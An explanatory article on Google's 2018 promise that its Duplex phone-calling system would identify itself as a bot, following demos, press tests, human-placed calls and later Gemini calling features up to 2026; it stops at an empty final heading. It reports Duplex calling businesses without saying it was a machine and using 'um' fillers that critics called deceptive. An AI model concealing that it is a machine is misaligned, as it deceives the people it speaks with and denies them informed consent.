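# Google's 2018 promise that Duplex would identify itself as a bot

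## The May 2018 demonstration and what Google promised

On 8 May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a system that phones businesses and talks to them on a user's behalf. In one call Duplex asked a hair salon for an appointment, and in the other it asked a restaurant for a table. It did not mention being a machine in either call, and critics accused Google of deceiving the employees who had answered. Google responded on 10 May by promising that Duplex would be "appropriately identified" when it called. The promise concerned the people who answer such calls, who, unlike the user who requested the call, have only the voice to tell them who is calling.

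Pichai presented Duplex at I/O, Google's annual developer conference, as a new feature of the Google Assistant, the voice-controlled helper on phones and smart speakers. The user would give a date and time, and the Assistant would book online if possible and otherwise phone the business. Scott Huffman (2018), the Assistant's vice-president of engineering, gave the commercial reason in *The future of the Google Assistant*. Google's own research had found that 60 percent of small businesses that relied on customer bookings had no online booking system. Google planned to start testing that summer with restaurant reservations, haircut appointments and questions about holiday opening hours.

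### How Duplex worked in 2018

Duplex could not hold a general conversation. In *Google Duplex*, the launch post of 8 May, the engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained that they had confined it to "closed domains", tasks narrow enough to explore extensively, and had trained its understanding separately for each. During a call, speech-recognition software turned the employee's words into text. A recurrent neural network, which takes in a signal piece by piece and carries information forward, then produced a reply from that text, features of the audio, the history of the conversation and the details of the request. A synthetic voice read the reply aloud. Google had trained the network on anonymized phone conversations. Because people expect an instant answer to "hello?", Duplex sometimes bypassed the network for faster, rougher methods that responded in under a tenth of a second.

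The engineers also gave the voice disfluencies such as "um" and "uh". Duplex inserted them where it joined very different units of sound, or to cover a wait while it was still processing. When it recognized that it could not complete a task, such as scheduling an unusually complex appointment, it signalled to a human operator, who could finish it. Operators also monitored calls in real time while the system was learning a new domain. People were therefore part of the service from the start, which affects how much of it a promise about "the system" covers.

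### The two recordings

Pichai told the audience that they would hear the Assistant "actually calling a real salon", according to The Singju Post's transcript of the keynote. A woman answered, and Duplex, in a female voice, said that it was "calling to book a woman's haircut for a client" and wanted an appointment on 3 May. When the employee asked for a second to look, Duplex said "Mm-hmm". Noon was taken, so Duplex asked for a time between ten and twelve, and the employee offered ten o'clock.

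The salon employee learned the purpose of the call and that the caller was acting for somebody else. A human personal assistant might also have said "a client", and on the recording the employee responds as she would to a person, so it is fairly safe to infer that she believed the caller was human. More than a week later, Google had still not said whether the businesses knew they were speaking with software, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded*.

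In the restaurant call, a male voice began "Hi, umm" and asked for a table on Wednesday the 7th, according to the transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Google's AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018). The voice never mentioned a client. The employee mistook the date for a party of seven, and Duplex corrected her, saying the table was for four. She explained that the restaurant took reservations only for larger groups, and Duplex asked how long the wait usually was. The call ended without a booking. Pichai praised how the Assistant handled the misunderstanding and spoke of getting "the expectation right for both businesses and users", but did not mention disclosure.

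Some listeners doubted that the recordings were genuine. For Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018), reporters phoned more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one answered with its name, which neither business in the recordings did. The recordings also had no audible background noise, and neither employee asked for a phone number. Google declined to name the businesses even in confidence, and did not answer a question about editing. In late June, according to 9to5Google's *Google Duplex testing begins this summer as Google addresses criticism* (2018), the company said that the calls were real and that it had edited them to remove personal information. That explains the missing names and perhaps why neither employee is heard asking for a phone number, but not the lack of background noise, although Axios also heard none on some of its own calls.

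Reporters also identified a restaurant, Hongs Gourmet in Saratoga, California, partly from a photograph of two Duplex engineers eating a meal that Duplex had booked. An employee there said that the Assistant had called and that Google had given no warning, according to PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?*. The call Pichai played did not end in a booking, so the restaurant may be from another recording in the launch post. Even so, the employee's account is direct evidence that Google called at least one business without warning.

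### The argument over the voice

The best-known criticism came from Zeynep Tufekci, a professor at the University of North Carolina who studies the social effects of technology. In tweets quoted in South Carolina Public Radio's *Google's New Voice Bot Sounds, Um, Maybe Too Real* (2018), Tufekci objected to the missing disclosure and to Google's having added "'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end". Tufekci argued that as machines get better at doing human things, designers should create reliable signals to distinguish them from people. The entrepreneur Anil Dash said that people must give informed consent to any interaction with technology, and that Duplex failed this test "by design". Thomas King, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, saw the same fault in the experiment itself. In a TechCrunch article excerpted in The Loop's *Duplex shows Google failing at ethical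 and creative AI design* (2018), King said its main hypothesis seemed to be whether people could tell the voice from a real person's, when Google could have studied the user's experience instead.

Duplex's failure to say it was a machine and its imitation of human hesitation are separate complaints, and disclosure fully resolves only the first. An "um" is unlikely to mislead someone who already knows the caller is software, but it can mislead someone who heard a vague or hurried introduction, because each later hesitation suggests a human caller. The wording of the disclosure therefore matters more when the voice sounds more natural.

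Google gave practical reasons for Duplex's natural voice. Huffman rejected an obviously robotic one in Bloomberg's *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018), saying, "People will probably hang up." Huffman later told reporters that early prototypes had sounded unnatural and that many of the people they called had hung up or failed to complete the task. In June, Huffman told The Washington Post, in an article the Daily Herald ran as *Why Google's new AI assistant tells you it's a robot*, that Google preferred to disclose that Duplex was a robot and "fit into people's workflows" rather than make it sound robotic and have people treat it like a robot.

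Disfluencies can help the listener as well as disguise a machine. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* that an "umm" before a piece of information gives the listener a moment to prepare for it. But Baumann doubted that Duplex placed its fillers so strategically, and he saw "clear ethical implications" in having people talk to a machine without knowing it.

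The evidence about hang-ups is hard to interpret. Google gave no figures, and fewer people might hang up either because the voice was easier to talk to or because they took it for a person. The technology writer John Gruber thought it disingenuous to deny the second reason, and asked why the Assistant did not say "um" to its own users, who know they are talking to software. But he was undecided about whether the trick was wrong, since the restaurant would have received a call anyway, the call took about as long as a human's would have, and nobody lost anything by it.

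David Pogue defended Duplex on different grounds in Scientific American's *Google's Duplex AI Scares Some People, but I Can't Wait for It*. He accepted that the employees "clearly didn't know" what they were talking to, but thought the fears overblown, since Duplex could handle only a few kinds of call and receptionists would get used to it as people had got used to Siri. He also passed on an assurance from Rishi Chandra, a Google vice-president, that the company wanted to be "very transparent that this is coming from Google". Pogue's argument is weaker if Google does not deliver that transparency, whereas Gruber's holds whether or not the employee ever learns the truth.

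### What Google wrote

Google had raised the possibility of disclosure before the criticism began. Before the keynote, Yossi Matias, who co-wrote the launch post, told CNET that the released software would likely tell people they were talking to a digital assistant. CBS News republished the interview as *Google's Duplex could make Assistant the most lifelike AI yet*. The launch post was less definite. Leviathan and Matias called transparency "a key part" of a good experience and wrote that they wanted "to be clear about the intent of the call", so that the business would know what it was about. Huffman's post of the same day used nearly the same words.

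A caller can state the intent of a call, meaning its purpose, without revealing who or what is calling. In the salon recording, Duplex made its intent clear by saying in its opening sentence that it was calling to book a woman's haircut, but the employee still had no reason to think that she was speaking to a machine. Google could therefore have kept to the wording of 8 May without changing the call.

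Fast Company asked whether Duplex would definitely identify itself as a bot. Instead of a yes or no, Google replied with another line from the launch post: "We'll be experimenting with the right approach over the coming months." Google issued its May 2018 statement a day later, and Ladders' *Google won't confirm if AI assistant will identify itself as a robot* (2018) quoted it in full. "We are designing this feature with disclosure built-in," a spokesman said, adding that "we'll make sure the system is appropriately identified". In the rest of the statement, Google welcomed the discussion, repeated that transparency was important, and described the I/O recordings as "an early technology demo" on which it would take feedback.

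This went further than the launch post, because the thing to be identified was now the system and no longer the purpose of the call. "Built-in" also suggests a standing part of the product that users could not simply leave out. But Google left most of the practical questions open:

- **The words.** Google did not commit Duplex to calling itself a robot, a machine or an automated system. "Appropriately" left the choice to the company.
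- **The timing.** A disclosure in the first sentence and an honest answer to a suspicious employee would both fit the statement. Only the first would reach an employee who suspected nothing.
- **Calls by people.** "The system" most naturally means the software. Google did not say whether an employee should hear anything special on a human-placed call, in which a call-centre worker does the talking from the start, or when an operator takes over partway.
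- **How long it lasts.** The statement described a feature still in design. Google set no end date, but did not say either that the promise would bind later versions or successors.

Many headlines filled these gaps in. Gizmodo's *Google Swears Its Duplex AI Assistant Will Tell You It's a Bot* attributed to Google a word it had not used, although the article noted that the company had not specified what "appropriately identified" meant. The Irish News' *Google's AI phone calling software will not pretend to be human* (2018) reported that Duplex would identify itself when starting a conversation, although Google had not said when it would do so. Statt, in The Verge's *Google now says controversial AI voice calling system will identify itself*, wrote more cautiously that the statement "seems to mean" some kind of verbal announcement that the caller is an AI. Ladders drew nearly the opposite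 conclusion from the same statement and complained that Google would not confirm any disclosure at the start of a call.

The stronger reading still spread quickly. On 14 May, Shane Mac, the head of a company that makes automated assistants, told NPR that Google had promised a disclosure "that it is a robot before it gets on the phone". WOSU Public Media carried the interview as *Google's 'Duplex' Raises Ethical Questions* (2018).

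In *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, BuzzFeed News reporter Montgomery asked Google whether it meant disclosing that an AI was calling, that the AI might be recording, or something else. Google declined to elaborate. A spokesperson said the company did not yet know how the disclosure would sound and would have to test how users responded. The closest thing to a draft was a line Huffman had suggested to Bloomberg the day before the statement: "I'm the Google assistant and I'm calling for a client." That names the product, but "assistant" is also a human job, so an employee who had never heard of the Google Assistant might have thought a person was calling.

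### The staff meeting

At Google's weekly staff meeting on Thursday 17 May, executives gave employees their first full demonstration of Duplex and told them that the bot would identify itself as the Google Assistant, according to people familiar with the discussion who spoke to Bloomberg. In certain jurisdictions, it would also say that the line was being recorded. California, Washington, Florida and Massachusetts were among the states that required both parties' consent to record a phone call. A recording notice alone would not tell people they were talking to a bot, since human call-centre workers record their calls too. A Google spokesman declined to comment on the meeting, so these details did not become part of the public promise.

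The executives also assured staff that the Duplex team had been thinking about disclosure and the ethics of the calls long before the keynote. Matias's remark to CNET supports this. But Huffman and Nick Fox, another executive on the Assistant, told The Washington Post in June that they had decided Duplex should identify itself at the start of the call after experts argued that people should be able to consent before talking to a bot. They said legal considerations had played no part, and no law clearly required disclosure at the time. The team may well have discussed disclosure for a long time, but by its own executives' account, outside criticism helped change it from a likely feature to a definite one.

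## What Duplex said in press tests and early real calls, 2018 to 2019

Google first let outsiders hear the disclosure in late June 2018, about seven weeks after the keynote. Pressman (2018) reported in *Data Sheet—Google's Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* that the company had bought out two restaurants for a day, THEP Thai in New York and Oren's Hummus Shop in Mountain View, California. Reporters stood in for the staff and took reservation calls from Duplex.

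The reporters all knew that software was calling. In New York, according to Digital Trends' *Can I book a table for Thursday?*, an engineer entered a time and party size that the reporters had suggested, and the caller ID showed the Assistant's name. But the calls were live, and Engadget wrote that Google let reporters try to confuse the system however they liked. Google did not let the Associated Press share audio or video of its test, so the evidence for what Duplex said there is the agency's transcript.

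### The June 2018 scripts

*Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) reports that in Mountain View, Duplex told the Associated Press reporter it wanted to make a reservation, then said, "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." Digital Trends reported almost the same opening for the New York calls. *Google's human-like speaking AI will soon start booking restaurant, hair salon reservations* (Lee, 2018) gives a version in which Duplex says it will "need to" record the call.

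9to5Google reported that Google used a different opening in a promotional video published on 27 June. The voice began, "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant calling to make a reservation for a client", and added, "This automated call will be recorded." TechRadar heard Duplex combine the two openings, introducing itself first as the Google Assistant and then as the automated booking service.

Both scripts contain the word "automated", which the executives had not mentioned when they described the disclosure to Google's staff in May. The live script is clearer because it uses the word to describe the caller, so an employee who has never heard of the Google Assistant can still understand the disclosure. The script in the video uses it to describe the call, in a sentence that people may half-ignore because so many companies announce that they are recording. The live disclosure did not always open the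 conversation, however. KQED's *Google's New Phone Assistant Sounds Eerily Human. Is That a Good Thing?* describes a call, answered by its reporter, in which Duplex first said only that it was calling to make a reservation. It gave the disclosure in its second turn, after the reporter asked how she could help and before they discussed any details of the booking.

Nick Fox, the Assistant executive, repeated that Google had discussed transparency internally before the keynote. "I think at I/O we told part of a story," he said, according to Lee.

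The video used the word "automated" only in its sentence about recording, so a call without that sentence would also lack the word. Pogue wrote that August, in Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, that the part about recording played only where the law required it. There is no sign that Google dropped "automated" elsewhere, and Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service* told readers to expect Duplex to identify itself as automated even in places where it said nothing about recording.

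The New York calls could have shown how Duplex opened a call without the recording notice, because VentureBeat did not list New York among the states that require both parties' consent. But Duplex gave the notice at THEP Thai anyway, and VentureBeat reported that by March 2019 it was giving the notice in all states. For the months in between, the evidence is what Google told reporters, and none of these outlets published the opening of an automated call that lacked the notice.

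### Questions, refusals and hang-ups

The Popular Science reporter accepted Duplex's proposed time, then said its voice sounded a little weird and asked, "are you a human, or are you a computer?" Duplex answered that it was an automated Google voice service calling for a client, and carried on with the booking. It had already said this at the start of the call, but a truthful answer to a direct question would give an employee who had missed the opening a second chance to learn what was calling.

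The Associated Press reporter instead asked what would happen if the restaurant did not want the call recorded. "Ok, uh we'll call you back on an unrecorded line," Duplex replied. A human operator phoned within minutes, completed the booking and said that Google would not send the restaurant any more Duplex calls. John Havens, who directed an ethics programme on autonomous systems at the engineers' association IEEE, told Nakashima that he was "deeply encouraged" by the upfront disclosure and that it would be "great" if a human calling back became the norm.

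Havens wanted people to have clear choices about how they deal with such systems. The test showed that people could ask to speak to a person, but Duplex did not offer that choice. The reporter had to object without being prompted, and objected to the recording rather than to the machine. An employee who didn't mind being recorded but preferred to speak to a person would have had to guess that objecting to the recording was the way to reach one.

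When Duplex could not follow a conversation, a person took over without anybody asking. This happened when Lee's colleague said that the chosen day was full and offered the next one, and when a Wired reporter asked about allergies and high chairs. Google said that Duplex completed about four in five calls without human help. In one New York call, Duplex said it was confused and was putting a supervisor on the line. In another, Engadget reported, it said it had to call in its manager. This wording is odd for a machine that has just identified itself, and an employee who missed the disclosure would think a junior member of staff was fetching the boss.

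Huffman again defended the natural voice by saying that people hung up on less natural ones, and this time he brought a recording of an early prototype. In it, a computerized, British-accented male voice tried to book a table for four and filled an awkward silence with a misplaced "Hello". As the team made the voice more natural, Huffman said, "with every step, we found that our success rate went up." He told KQED that disfluencies also signalled to restaurants that the call was not a scam.

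Huffman still gave no figures and did not say whether the team had improved anything besides the voice between versions. He also did not compare natural-sounding calls with and without a disclosure, which would show how much disclosure hurts a call's chance of success. Fox admitted that businesses had hung up on Duplex and said the coming trials were meant to find out why.

Engadget's reporter questioned whether the human-sounding voice was still worth having once Duplex had announced itself. She knew from the start that she was talking to a robot, so she found the voice "just distracting". She wanted to keep the disclosure but asked whether both sides needed to keep up a "polite pretense". The Digital Trends reporter was less bothered, but wrote that he would not have thought much about the exchange without the disclosure and the staged setting. Both reporters were listening for the disclosure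 in a quiet room. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, doubted that the disclosure would work as well on everybody and asked KQED, "How many people will that click with?"

### The Cafe Prague call

Google spent the summer testing Duplex with hand-picked users and businesses who knew about the tests, according to Scientific American. In November it opened the service to a small group of Pixel phone owners in New York, Atlanta, Phoenix and San Francisco. Google was not giving journalists access, but Duplex appeared on two phones that VentureBeat had for review, and Cafe Prague in San Francisco agreed to let VentureBeat's reporters film a call from the restaurant's side.

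*Video Shows Google Duplex Making a Real Restaurant Reservation* includes a transcript of the call and notes that the hostess was a willing participant. Duplex said at the start that it was calling "for a client", and then, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded." It asked for a table for two at seven the next evening, in the name of Anna. The call lasted about 37 seconds, and the word "automated" did not occur in it.

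Compared with the June video, this looked like a retreat. A VentureBeat columnist compared the two openings and found that Google had removed the part that made it "crystal clear this is not a human calling". The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* made the same comparison, and BGR's *Google Duplex Phone Calls Aren't Doing A Good Job* concluded that Google had not settled on specific enough wording.

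On 26 November VentureBeat added a correction saying that a human had been speaking the whole time. Most of Google's calls were automated, but call-centre workers placed others to provide what Google called a manual baseline. The software announced at the start that it was automated, while the workers said only that they were calling from Google and that the call would be recorded. The Verge reported that Google considered this sufficient for a human caller and maintained that it was keeping its promise.

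By this account, the caller was a person, so the Cafe Prague call did not break the promise. But it showed how easily listeners who expect software can mistake a person for it. Before the correction, the writer who transcribed the call had admired the software's use of a contraction in "It's for two people" and its friendly "Bye-bye". The VentureBeat columnist, who had watched the video many times, thought the pauses were a little too long and had convinced himself that the voice was not human.

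An employee faces the same difficulty with less time to think. Under Google's rule, a caller who doesn't say "automated" is a person, but only someone who knows the rule can infer that. Anyone else who hears a smooth voice calling "from Google" may well guess wrong. The Verge proposed that every caller mention the Google Assistant, which would explain the service better but might make a human caller sound even more like a machine.

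Mistaking a person for a machine probably does the employee little harm. The rule is a bigger problem for anyone checking the promise, because a call without the word "automated" could have been placed by a person, or by Duplex in breach of the rule. The caller might answer if asked directly, but anyone with only a recording has to rely on Google to know which it was. In this case, people familiar with the tests also gave The Verge an explanation.

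Business Insider's *Here's how to use Duplex, Google's crazy new service* offers better evidence about automated calls from the same rollout. Its reporter booked tables at several restaurants through the Assistant and phoned them afterwards. Employees said that Duplex had immediately identified itself and that they could easily tell the voice was automated. The article does not mention warning the restaurants in advance. If they were not warned, this was a fairer test than the staged calls in June. But the article does not quote the employees or say how many there were, and it relies on their recollections, with no recording to check them against.

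### Restaurants in 2019

Huffman (2019) announced in *Book a table with the Google Assistant across the country*, on 6 March, that Duplex would now work on all Pixel phones in 43 states. The exceptions were Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska and Texas, where Google said it wanted to "carefully respect local/state laws" but did not name the laws. According to The Verge's *Google Duplex automated restaurant reservations expand to 43 US states*, Duplex still said at the start of a call that it was an automated system and would record the conversation. Google declined to tell VentureBeat whether people would continue to place some of the calls.

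Two months later, a reporter for The Verge looked at how restaurants were handling Duplex in *One year later, restaurants are still confused by Google Duplex*. The bartender at Sweet Afton, an Irish pub in Queens, New York, had never heard of Duplex but agreed to try it. Twenty minutes later she was ignoring its calls because the caller ID showed "Google" and she thought they were spam. She answered the fourth call, listened without speaking and hung up "a little freaked out". When the reporter asked whether the caller had introduced itself as a robot and warned her about recording, she could not exactly recall, and said that in a loud pub she "can't hear every word".

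A waitress at a Thai restaurant owned by the reporter's parents took the call during a lunch rush. She did not notice the caller ID and could not remember whether the caller had mentioned recording. She said she would never have guessed that it was an AI, and added, "It even stuttered a little." In Jacksonville, Oregon, a restaurant owner tried the service on his own staff while he listened in. They did not believe him when he told them afterwards that the caller was software.

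These accounts do not show that Duplex had stopped identifying itself, though they seem to contradict Business Insider's. The bartender did not deny hearing a disclosure, and the waitress did not remember the recording notice either, which Google was by then supposed to be giving on every call. They may have missed a sentence spoken quickly at the busiest time of day. That would support Banafa's doubt, since a caller can say the right words to someone who does not take them in. The ignored calls at Sweet Afton also suggest that identification can make people less willing to take a call. A manager at another restaurant in Queens told The Verge that he often avoided calls that looked like sales calls.

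Another possible explanation, which the reporter could not have known about that week, is that a call-centre worker stepped in. After the bartender hung up, a second caller with a different voice rang to confirm the name on the booking. "This one was Irish!" the bartender said. Google may have given Duplex more than one voice. But if the second caller was a person, they had no reason to say "automated", and the Oregon staff who refused to believe a robot had called could also have been right.

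### The New York Times test

A larger test that The New York Times published on 22 May 2019 partly supported this explanation. Its reporters used Duplex to try to book tables at more than a dozen restaurants. Four bookings succeeded, three of them through calls placed by people. *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019), on the trade site Voicebot, described one of those three calls, to Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California. The restaurant's host remarked on the caller's Irish accent. Asked whether he was a robot, the caller laughed and said, "No, I'm not a robot." Google confirmed that he was human.

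The caller was telling the truth, but an employee had no way to check. He had also opened with much the same script as the software, saying that he was calling from Google and that the call might be recorded, though he went through it a little faster. The one fully automated call went very well. Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019) repeated a remark by the waiter who took it: "It's like a real person talking." His remark is evidence that the voice sounded natural, but it doesn't show what Duplex had told him about itself.

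Google told the Times that about 25 percent of all calls began with a human, and that a human intervened at some point in about 15 percent of those that began with the automated system. Out of 100 calls, then, software started about 75 and people intervened in about 11 of those, which leaves about 64 that were automated from beginning to end. The Verge's *A quarter of Google Duplex calls are actually placed by humans* seems to treat the 15 percent as a share of all calls, which would leave 60, but Google's wording as Voicebot quoted it supports 64.

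In June 2018, Google said that Duplex could finish four in five calls on its own. That does not contradict the 2019 numbers, which also count calls that Google never gave to the software. The comparable figure for 2019 is 85 percent of the calls that software began.

Human callers made three of the four Times bookings, a much higher share than the 25 percent Google reported. If Google's figure were right and the bookings were a random sample of Duplex calls, three or more human callers would come up only about one time in twenty. The bookings were not a random sample, however. Google told Android Authority that it passed a call to a person when, for example, the name on the booking looked like a prank, the user's phone number was not American or the restaurant was in a hotel. It had used a human for Lao Thai Kitchen because it did not know whether the restaurant took reservations. A handful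 of small restaurants could easily include several such cases, and the count leaves out attempts that did not end in a booking. The Times result therefore gives little reason to reject Google's figure, but it does not independently confirm it.

Voicebot complained that Google had never indicated that people were involved. The complaint was unfair, because Google had explained its human callers to two news sites, VentureBeat and BGR, six months earlier. But restaurants were still hearing one of two similar openings, and they knew nothing about the checks that determined which one they got.

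The tests support Google on a narrow point. In these two years, every automated call whose opening a reporter wrote down included a disclosure, and a person made the one well-documented call that lacked one. But nearly all those openings come from two days of calls that Google staged for people who were expecting them. The only evidence about ordinary calls to busy staff is a few employees' conflicting memories, and none of these outlets recorded an automated call to someone who wasn't expecting it.

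## Google's disclosure from 2020 to the Gemini calls of 2026

In October 2020 Google claimed that it was already keeping its 2018 promise. "We always disclose that you're speaking with an automated system," the company wrote in *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, a post about its progress with Duplex. This was firmer than the May 2018 phrase "appropriately identified" because it specified what people would be told about the caller and allowed no exceptions. But Google did not say when in a call the disclosure came, and it published no script or audit with the claim.

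By then Duplex had completed more than a million bookings. It was also phoning businesses for Google itself, to check details such as opening hours and takeaway options for their Search and Maps listings. Google had begun these calls at scale in the United States in 2019 and extended them to eight countries when the pandemic started. It had since updated listings over 3 million times.

Google also said that 99 percent of Duplex calls were now entirely automated. In 2019, people placed about a quarter of the calls, so a call without a disclosure could easily have been one of theirs. If people take part in only one call in a hundred, human involvement can account for very few missing disclosures. A tester who found several in a small sample would have good reason to suspect that the software had failed to identify itself.

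The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Google's figure was for "calls made by Duplex", which might exclude calls that workers placed from the start. In that case, the comparable 2019 figure is 85 percent, and the number of human-placed calls is unknown. Duplex had also taken on many short calls about opening hours. These are probably easier to complete than bookings, so they would raise the overall rate even if Duplex had become no better at booking tables.

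People still make some of the calls. *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts*, a current Google support page for business owners, says that calls sometimes come from "a manual operator" but doesn't say how an operator opens the conversation.

On the same page Google gives two sample openings, both for calls that collect information for listings. In one, the caller says it is phoning from Google Maps to update the business's hours and adds, "This is an automated service, so this call is recorded". In the other, the caller says it is helping people find restaurants and adds, "This is an automated service from Google". In both, the caller gives its purpose, then the disclosure, and only then asks a question, so an employee learns that the call is automated before having to answer. But both put the disclosure in the same sentence as the recording notice, as Google's promotional video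 of June 2018 did. Google offers the samples to help owners tell its calls from scams. A scammer could recite them too, which may be why Google also says that its automated calls come from designated numbers.

### Price checks from Google Search

Duplex attracted less attention over the next few years. Android Authority's *What is Google Duplex and how do you use it?* (2024) describes it as still active in most of the United States and some other countries. By then it also made general appointments and asked restaurants about waiting times.

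Google began offering calls to local businesses from its search results in early 2025, at first for categories such as auto shops and nail salons, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026). It released the feature more widely in July. Someone looking for a pet groomer could choose "Have AI check pricing" and enter the dog's breed, the services wanted and a date. The software then phoned several groomers and sent the answers by email or text. Google says each call begins with an announcement that it comes from an automated Google system on behalf of a user, Thubron reports in *Hate calling businesses?*. In his account, the announcement doesn't include the user's name, which is hardly necessary for a price request.

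Google extended the service to home repair and other trades in the summer of 2026. Retail Insider reported that the disclosure stayed much the same, with the caller identifying itself as an automated system acting for a customer and Google monitoring and recording the call. Neither article describes a call that its writer heard.

A business can refuse these calls in two ways, according to a Google help page about calls made for customers. Whoever answers can say something like "Please stop calling my business", or the owner can change the settings in the company's Business Profile, the account that controls its listing. The profile has separate switches for calls about customer enquiries and calls to keep the listing up to date. A business that opts out may still occasionally get manual calls to confirm its information.

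The spoken method is quick, but employees have to know it exists, and Google doesn't mention it in either of its sample openings. The Associated Press test showed the same weakness in 2018.

Google does not make these calls for customers in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. In 2019 it left out these five states as well as Kentucky and Texas.

### Call for Me

On 24 September 2026 Google released an early version of Call for Me, which lets its general-purpose AI assistant, Gemini, make routine phone calls. It was open only to paying subscribers in the United States who owned a Pixel 11 phone and used the test version of Google's phone app. Gemini can change a pizza order or ask a hardware shop whether it has an item in stock. It can also work through phone menus and wait on hold.

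Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, reports that when a person comes on the line, Gemini introduces itself as an AI assistant and says that it is calling on the user's behalf. Oberoi does not say whether Gemini gives the user's name or repeats the introduction if a receptionist transfers the call. Without a repeated introduction, the second employee, like the salon worker in 2018, would not have been told that the caller was an AI. The user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point, so an employee who has just been told that the caller is an AI may then be talking to a person.

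These details come from Google. Lilly (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold*, wrote a day after the launch that his publication had not yet been able to test the feature. Neither Oberoi nor TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* mentions a way for businesses to opt out of Call for Me. Google's help page on customer calls covers requests made through Search and Maps, so it is unclear whether opting out there also stops calls from a Pixel owner's assistant.

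TechSpot also reports that Google's competitor Meta was testing similar calls by its Muse assistant, and that businesses began hanging up when they realized they were talking to an AI. Meta tried using human contractors instead, but this failed because of privacy concerns and problems with some call-centre operators. TechSpot gives no figures, but its report lends some support to Huffman's worry in 2018 that people would hang up on a machine. It also means that a company loses some calls by disclosing honestly. The people who hang up are using the choice that disclosure gives them.

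### Tasks in Gemini

Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced on 17 November that Tasks, a mode in which Gemini carries out errands, was now free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that Google restricts phone calls to the United States and excludes the same five states as before. Tasks still has far more potential callers than Call for Me, since the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users worldwide.

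Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the app, described using Tasks to arrange a service for his family's minivan. Gemini phoned the two nearest dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a time, all in under five minutes. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), it told the dealerships "right away" that it was an AI. Businesses could opt out at any time. Woodward was both the customer and the executive responsible for the product, and nobody has published the dealerships' account.

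Three days later, Google Research published *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. Two of its three authors, Matias and Leviathan, had written the 2018 launch post. The new article presented the calls in Tasks as the work of Duplex itself, so the May 2018 statement applies to them more clearly than to Call for Me, which Lilly called only "sort of a spiritual successor" to Duplex.

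Two news sites summarized what Google now says about the opening of a call. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*, writes that every call starts with a statement that an automated system is calling from Google. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), the restaurant hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. Either wording would be clearer than Huffman's first suggestion, "I'm the Google assistant". But neither site quotes a script, and they may be paraphrasing the same sentence.

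Neither summary mentions Gemini naming the user at the start of the call. According to GeekRadar, before dialling, Gemini shows the user the number and the information it will share, so a user approving a booking can presumably see whether that includes a name. Faisal says businesses can opt out through their Business Profile or by asking the system to stop during the call.

Coverage of the Search calls, Call for Me and Tasks includes no independent test or recording of a call. The evidence is therefore weaker than in June 2018, when reporters answered staged calls themselves. Evidence would now be easier to gather, because Tasks gives the user a transcript after each call, and any customer could check how Gemini introduced itself. Google produces the transcript, however, so a recording made by the business would be better evidence.

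### From single-task models to Gemini

The first Duplex needed many examples of each kind of call before it could make one. By 2022, GeekRadar reports, Google was using LaMDA, a language model designed for dialogue, on live calls. LaMDA could handle less predictable replies, while other software tracked the conversation's progress. Google's Gemini 4 models now handle the understanding, planning and conversation, according to Faisal. They work from a written description of the errand, including any alternatives the user would accept. Specialist audio and timing models help Gemini determine when to let the other person speak.

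If a restaurant can only offer a table half an hour later, its reply no longer has to fit a pattern that Duplex learned in training. If the restaurant asks for something the user hasn't approved, such as a deposit by card, Gemini ends the call and reports back to the user. In 2018, a human operator would often have taken over when Duplex could not handle a call. Returning the decision to the user removes one reason for a human to come on the line partway through, though Google has not said that it has stopped using operators on these calls.

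The change may affect how reliably Gemini discloses that it is a bot, because a general model composes its own sentences. Google could play a fixed announcement before the model starts to talk, which would make the opening identical on every call, or it could instruct the model to disclose. An instruction is more flexible, but the model might shorten or omit the disclosure when an employee talks over the greeting. Neither Faisal nor GeekRadar reports which method Google uses or how it checks that the disclosure was made, and Google doesn't explain this on its help pages for businesses. The accounts of the launch also don't cover what Gemini answers when asked whether it is human. Duplex answered truthfully in the Popular Science test, but that was a different system under the same name.

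### Friends and family

Google may be preparing to let Gemini call people as well as businesses. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck, 2026) described screens found in unreleased app code in October, with "Mom" and "John" as examples of people to call. Gemini would mostly deliver messages or ask simple questions and report the answers. The people it called could apparently opt out. Some related settings did not work yet, and Schenck cautioned that Google might never release the feature.

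Whether the 2018 promise would cover calls to private individuals depends on which words one relies on. The May 2018 statement referred to "this feature", which meant a tool for phoning businesses, and to "the system", which is broader. The 2020 claim was addressed to "you", meaning anyone who answers a Duplex call. However, Google says on its page about fraudulent calls that its automated calls are only for businesses with public phone numbers. Calls to private individuals would need a new rule, and Google could write one without contradicting its promises so far.

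The reason for the promise applies at least as strongly to calls to a relative. A restaurant expects calls from strangers, but if Gemini called a mother from her son's phone number, she would think he was speaking, and the disclosure would have to correct her in the first few words. She also has no Business Profile in which to turn the calls off.

### What the calls cost businesses

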